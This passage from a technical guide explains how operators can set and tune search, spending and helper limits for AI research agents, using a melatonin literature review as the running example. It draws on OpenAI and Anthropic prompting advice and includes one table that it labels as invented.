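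The harness attaches the counts and the final cost, which the agent can't know while it is still writing. The sentence about Chinese databases follows a warning in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide against automatically treating a lack of evidence as a factual "no".

The refusal also shows a weakness in the policy. The user refused a helper, but may not have meant to rule out Chinese-language trials. The lead agent had 12 searches left and could have looked for those trials itself. A better request would offer three choices: approve the helper, have the lead agent do the search, or leave the trials out.

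### When clauses conflict

After the 16th search, clause 5 required the agent to stop searching, but clause 7 required it to search once for retractions. Clause 7 comes first in the order of priority, so the agent made one more search.

If the agent had already made 20 searches, it would have skipped the check because clause 1 comes before clause 7. It would then have reported that it had not looked for retractions. An operator who considers that unacceptable in a medical review can have the harness reserve one of the 20 searches for the check.

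The harness has to follow the same order as the text. If it blocks every search after five searches that add nothing, it will also block the retraction check, regardless of clause 8. It therefore needs to allow one more search that the agent labels as a retraction check.

Conflicts also arise when an operator combines wording from different places. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra may stop to ask questions when users expect it to continue, and may delegate less than they want. OpenAI therefore offers one sample prompt that tells the agent not to settle for a partial solution to save time, effort or tokens, and another that tells it to delegate whenever that could save time or improve quality. An operator who pasted both above the melatonin policy would undermine the clauses on stopping and helpers.

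Anthropic found similar conflicts in transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code. Its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) gives the example of a request that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude generally worked out what the user wanted, but doing so took more reasoning. That uses some extra tokens when the conflict is over coding style, but a wrong guess about a spending limit could cost much more.

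With GPT-6 Astra, unclear or conflicting guidance in an instruction file can also make the agent pause and leave the work unfinished. OpenAI strongly recommends checking AGENTS.md and similar files for such guidance. It also suggests asking the agent to name the file that made it stop, quote the relevant instruction, and separate what the instruction requires from the agent's interpretation. The same details would be useful in a closing report, because a reader could then tell whether the agent stopped under clause 5 or because it misread clause 4.

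OpenAI's sample priority rule puts the user's instructions above those in a skill, which is a file of guidance for a particular kind of task. That works when the user also pays the bill. In a company, a user who types "be as thorough as possible" may not be authorized to spend more than $4. The policy should name who can raise each limit, and the harness should accept a change only from that person.

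### Revising the numbers from logs

The first numbers will probably be wrong, so the operator needs logs to improve them. Each entry should record the type of call, the query or address, whether the call failed, its cost, and whether the final report cited anything the call found. OpenAI's deep research models already label each web call by type, so customers can count searches and page reads separately.

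Anthropic began testing its own research system with about 20 queries that reflected real use. It found this was enough because early prompt changes can have very large effects, such as raising a success rate from 30% to 80%. But 20 runs are too few to rule out uncommon failures. If none breaks a limit, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 14%.

The number of the last search that contributed to the report is more informative than the total number of searches in each run. If most runs make 20 searches but find their last cited study by the 12th, the cap is too high. If cited studies keep turning up at the 19th and 20th searches, it is probably too low. Before raising the cap, the operator should read the records of a few of those runs, because more searches won't help much if the queries are bad. When Anthropic received complaints that its agents missed obvious information,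 it needed full records of the runs to tell bad queries from poor sources and failing tools.

Logs can also test the rule about five searches in a row. The operator takes runs made without the rule, finds the point where each would have stopped, and checks whether a later search found a study that the report cited. These results for 40 runs are invented:

| Searches in a row with nothing new | Runs that would have lost a cited study | Searches saved per run |
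|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 of 40 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 2 of 40 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 1 of 40 | 1.2 |

Raising the limit from three to five would add 60 searches across the 40 runs and keep seven of those runs from losing a study. Unproductive searches cost 12 cents each in the simulated run, so this comes to about $1 for each run protected. Raising the limit from five to seven would add another 56 searches and protect one more run, for nearly $7. Five is therefore a sensible choice if avoiding such a loss is worth between $1 and $7. For a review that will inform treatment, it could easily be worth more than $7, and seven would then be the better choice.

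These rates are rough because there were only 40 runs. Two losses in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%. The agent might also have searched differently if it had known about the rule.

When a run stops at 20 searches, the operator can't tell from its log whether the 21st would have found a useful study. An operator who looks only at such runs may therefore think the cap is correct when it is too low. One remedy is to let one run in ten continue to 40 searches, with a higher spending cap, and use those runs to set the limit for the others.

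Operators should change one thing at a time. In its GPT-5.6 guide, OpenAI recommends removing one group of instructions, examples or tools, then rerunning the same tests. A run that uses less is an improvement only if its answers still pass. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, shorter standing instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional, and they may not carry over to research. They are still a reason to delete a clause that never affects a run, unless it guards against something rare but serious.

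### Good heuristics or fixed numbers

Anthropic says its prompts for research agents focus on "instilling good heuristics rather than rigid rules". Its examples include breaking a hard question into smaller ones, judging the quality of sources, and changing the search in response to new information. A fixed search limit can't replace these heuristics, because twenty searches may be far too many for a question that a recent Cochrane review has already answered and too few for one that researchers have studied under several names.

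Anthropic's experience with Claude Code supports removing rules as models improve. For newer models such as Claude Opus 5, the company deleted over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Anthropic replaced a rule to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line, with an instruction to match the surrounding code. The old rule had prevented many bad comments by earlier models, but it was wrong for complex code that needed a longer explanation.

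That result is weak evidence about spending limits, because Anthropic reports it for coding tests, which may not show whether an agent spent too much or opened a site it should have avoided. The example also concerns style, where a bad decision does little harm and is easy to reverse. In the same article, Anthropic advises against constraining the model too tightly "except in highly important areas", which could include money and private data.

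Anthropic also uses many fixed numbers. Besides the effort scale in its research prompts, it set explicit guardrails to keep agents from getting out of control. The sample code for its *Build an orchestration mode* allows at most ten helpers at once, 200 subtasks in total, 15 turns for each helper and 30 for the main agent. Helpers can therefore take up to 3,000 turns in total. These limits are far too high to guide an ordinary job, but they will stop one that has gone wrong.

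OpenAI distinguishes between the two kinds of rule more explicitly in its GPT-5.5 guide. It reserves words such as "always" and "never" for things that must hold every time, such as safety rules and actions that should never happen. For judgement calls, including when to search again, it prefers rules that describe the circumstances. Its retrieval budget is one such rule and should work well for short factual questions. However, one of the budget's reasons to search again is that the user asked for exhaustive coverage. Users who want a literature review nearly always ask for that, so the agent would almost never have to stop under this rule.

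Fixed numbers suit the melatonin policy's limits on searches, page reads and spending, because software can count all three and a mistake can be expensive. The site list should be equally strict, though the user can add to it. Heuristics suit the choices within those limits, such as which query to try next, which trials to read in full and whether to request an unlisted site. They also suit the closing report, except for the list of what it must include.

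The stopping clause needs both the agent and the harness. Only the agent can judge whether a paper adds something to its notes, but agents often keep searching even when they recognise that results are useless, so the harness should count the papers that add nothing. The helper clause also splits the decision, with the agent judging whether help would be useful and the user deciding whether to pay for it. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 coordinates helpers well, but still advises capping delegation when cost matters.
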